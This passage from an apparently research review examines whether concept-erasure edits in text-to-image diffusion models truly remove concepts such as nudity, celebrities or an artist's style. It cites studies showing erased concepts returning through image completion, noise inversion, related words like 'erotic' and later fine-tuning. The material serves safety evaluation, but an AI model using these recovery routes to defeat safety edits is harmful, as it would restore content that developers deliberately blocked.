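| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD, other layers | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
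| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

The UCE model turned an image that was still mostly noise, after 5 of 50 steps, into a picture in Van Gogh's style. When UCE took over after ten steps, the classifier recognised the concept in 62% of the pictures, compared with 78% when the unedited model finished its own, so recognition had mostly recovered. One would expect this if the edit only steers the model away from the concept.

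The model in the gradient ascent row almost never completed the concept from an unfinished image, although it received the same kind of images as the other models. This is partial evidence against the objection that the unfinished image already contains the concept and any model would complete it. But the model also failed to produce a recognisable picture of unrelated concepts about half the time, so some of its low scores may reflect general damage. The three methods that look most like removal also did the most harm to unrelated concepts.

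Several methods did well on one test and badly on another. STEREO seemed to erase the concept thoroughly when it was given an unfinished image after five steps, but not after ten. RECE withstood one kind of input search fairly well, but the concept returned in over a third of the pictures it completed from images left unfinished after five steps. The task vector method passed the completion test, but when part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* was masked, it filled the gap with a recognisable version.

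In this masking test, the classifier saw the whole picture, including the part the model hadn't drawn, so its scores are not much use. It recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of pictures for every method. CLIP similarity inside the masked area, which is more informative, was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for task vectors and 22.7 for STEREO.

The published version of the study adds a test in which a small classifier steers each step of image generation towards the erased concept. Lu and colleagues report that this test revealed traces even in models that had resisted the others. The result is harder to interpret than those of the other tests because the classifier has itself learned what the concept looks like and could supply some of what the model lacks.

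They also tracked what the models drew in place of the erased concept as the edits grew stronger. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one replacement, while ESD gave varied pictures, as the two accounts predict. This test can also mislead, because UCE replaces the concept's name with a chosen alternative and so can give consistent replacements without removing anything. They conclude that most existing methods steer the model away from a concept rather than remove it.

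### Does reconstructing a picture show that the model remembers it?

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested this in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, using images of six concepts and models edited with nine methods to erase those concepts. For each image, they used inversion to find a starting noise, then ran the edited model from that noise. The models reproduced the images well, with an average squared error of roughly 0.003 or less on pixel values between 0 and 1.

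A strange enough starting noise might produce almost anything, so the team also checked how probable each one was. For a grid $z$ of $D$ random numbers,

$$-\log p(z) = \frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi) + \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2}$$

They compared the values for erased concepts with those for ordinary photographs. On their scale, 1 means the two sets are equally close to normal noise, and a higher number means the erased concept needs noise that is less plausible. The highest score was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, and many edited models scored about the same as the unedited one. A single picture could also have at least ten widely separated starting points.

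However, the formula depends only on the length of $z$, so it can't be used to distinguish a properly random grid from one of the same length that contains a faint copy of the picture. A model with no particular memory of churches might be able to bring out that copy.

As a control, the team cut a picture of a church into small squares and shuffled them. They inverted the scrambled image through a model from which churches had supposedly been erased, regenerated it and put the squares back in order. CLIP similarity to "church" fell by only 10%, although a classifier's confidence fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001. Models aren't trained to draw shuffled churches, so the test must partly measure a general ability to reproduce any inverted picture.

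That ability has limits, since the squared error for the shuffled picture was about 0.03 and its starting noise was less probable. The formula gives 23,890 for that noise and 23,050 for the intact church's. With $D = 16{,}384$, these values correspond to noise vectors of length about 133 and 126, where 128 is typical. Rusanovsky and colleagues take this as a sign that the method measures something real. But a model that had seen many buildings and no churches would presumably also handle an intact church better than a shuffled one. The comparison uses a single picture, and it shows that the model is better at natural images than at scrambled ones.

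More seriously, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *TINA+* that even a network with random weights, which has learned no concepts, could produce a recognisable version of the target. Along the way, its intermediate images lost strength instead of approaching normal noise. The team therefore penalised such paths and repeated the search with an empty prompt. Erased concepts still came back across twelve erasure methods.

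This is the best evidence so far that a model can still draw a concept after prompting with its name no longer works. The control is fairly weak, because a random network can't draw anything. A model trained on everything except churches would be a better comparison, but neither study describes one.

### Related words that the edit misses

Sometimes an erased concept survives simply because the edit covered only part of it. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used ESD to erase "nudity" from a model. The model's noise estimates moved clearly for "nudity" and "naked", but only slightly for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". The edited model still produced nudity for 20% of the ordinary prompts that had always produced it in the original model.

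They suggest that "nudity" lies too far from the centre of this group of words. When they replaced it in ESD's training target with a vector optimised to lie near the centre, the figure fell to 6%. Their full method also did little harm to ordinary pictures, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 17.4, compared with 16.7 for the original model and 33.6 for SalUn. So stronger erasure doesn't always harm ordinary pictures as much as it did in Lu and colleagues' comparison.

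It is debatable whether these five words name one concept, and "impure" seems a stretch. But anyone who claims that a concept depends on one component must first decide which words and pictures belong to the concept. An edit that completely erases "nudity" could succeed under a narrow definition and fail under a broad one.

### Concepts that return after further training

Developers often fine-tune a published model on new images, for example to improve its portraits. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether this undoes an erasure when the new images don't show the erased concept. In one task they erased cars, ships and birds, then fine-tuned on other objects. In another they erased 100 celebrities, then fine-tuned on other celebrities. The table gives the share of pictures in which the erased objects or people were recognisable.

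| Method | Objects, before fine-tuning | Objects, after | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 19.2% | 99.0% | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| SHS | 39.9% | 99.9% | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| SalUn | 83.1% | 91.3% | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| SDD | 0.0% | 35.5% | 55.6% | 96.5% |
| MACE | 4.5% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 2.3% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

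The first five methods fine-tune the model to erase the concept, UCE calculates its edit directly, and MACE does some of both. Further fine-tuning can evidently reverse erasure done by fine-tuning, sometimes almost completely. SalUn's result for objects is weak evidence, because SalUn had hardly erased them. Some models even drew an erased object when prompted for something else, such as a car instead of an aeroplane.

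UCE did worst on Lu and colleagues' completion test, even though training on other celebrities doesn't repair the link it breaks between a name and its usual picture. These findings are compatible because the model can still draw the picture. The completion test detects that ability, but prompting with the name alone doesn't.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also studied a simplified linear model to explain why unrelated images can bring a concept back. They proved that the part of the fine-tuning update that affects the erased concept has a size of at least

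$$2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap between the concept and any direction in which the new images push the weights. If a picture of a lorry pushes the weights partly in the direction that cars use, it also restores some of the car. The guarantee is narrower than it may seem, since a single direction with no overlap makes $\gamma$ zero.

The proof also assumes that the earlier edit removed the concept completely, so under this assumption the concept returns because part of it is relearned from the new images. The same could explain some of the results in the table. A concept's return after fine-tuning is therefore weaker evidence that it survived the edit than its return in the completion test, which does not change the edited weights.

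*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) supports the idea that shared appearance matters. Aladawi, Alam and Karray fine-tuned edited models in ten stages, starting with the images closest in meaning to the erased concept. When ESD had edited the layers outside cross-attention, golf balls came back with the first 50 images and Van Gogh's style came back at the sixth checkpoint. When ESD had edited the cross-attention layers instead, golf balls came back at the fourth checkpoint and Van Gogh's style did not come back.

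They then tried to protect the erasure with extra training that avoids the weight directions used by a set of reference objects. The golf ball had returned at the first checkpoint without this training. It returned at the fourth when the reference objects were ping-pong balls, pearls, marbles and eggs, but at the second when they were tennis balls, footballs and basketballs. So what the model uses to draw a golf ball seems to overlap more with other small, smooth, white things than with other sports equipment.

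Aladawi and colleagues attribute the different results for golf balls and Van Gogh to the network storing objects in a concentrated form and spreading styles over many components. One object and one style are too few to establish this. The explanation also doesn't fit well with the SAE results, in which erasing a style often took only a single feature and erasing an object took more.

Training a model on pictures of the erased concept quickly brings it back. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) tested this on models edited with UCE and ESD, and concluded that the edits had only suppressed the concept for a limited set of prompts. But the model may instead be learning the concept afresh, which *Opt-In Art* (2024) shows can happen with styles. A model trained only on photographs learned to imitate an artist from a few examples, and in user studies its pictures were rated about as good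 as those of models trained on large numbers of paintings.

### What survival implies for localisation

If a concept returns after an edit, the model can still produce it another way, so the edit didn't remove anything the model needed to produce the concept. This doesn't show that the concept is stored everywhere, or even in more than one place.

After UCE changed the key and value matrices in cross-attention to erase Van Gogh's style, the model still produced the style when given an unfinished picture to complete. The model therefore doesn't need the original matrices to continue a Van Gogh, although they matter for getting from the name to the style. The completion test can't distinguish whether the brushstrokes depend on one later block or on twenty.

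The surviving route may also pass through the weights that the edit changed. ESD trains a layer to respond differently to certain prompts, but the same layer could still help draw the concept when the input is different. All seven methods that Lu and colleagues tested adjust weights in this way rather than deleting a component. A more direct test of whether a component is necessary would delete it, whether it is a single block or the weights that ConceptPrune selects, and then have the model finish a picture that the original model had started.

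Failure to recover a concept does not prove that it is gone. Gradient ascent came closest to passing every test, but a model that had become worse at generating images in general would get much the same scores, and another test might still recover the concept.

### When blocking the usual route is enough

For some purposes, it may not matter whether the model could still draw the concept. A company that runs a model on its own servers and accepts only written prompts mainly needs those prompts to stop producing the concept. Rusanovsky and colleagues' method requires full access to the weights, and the completion test requires the original model, so someone who wanted to imitate Van Gogh could use that model instead. Despite their results, Suriyakumar and colleagues call concept unlearning a valuable tool for developers.

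This reply is weaker when the developer publishes the weights, because fine-tuning is then part of normal use. It also depends on the edit blocking ordinary prompts. UCE does this well for a celebrity's name, with 0.4% recognition even after fine-tuning. But violence, self-harm and harassment have no single name to disconnect, and in the same study the UCE model produced unsafe pictures for 65% of the prompts before any fine-tuning.
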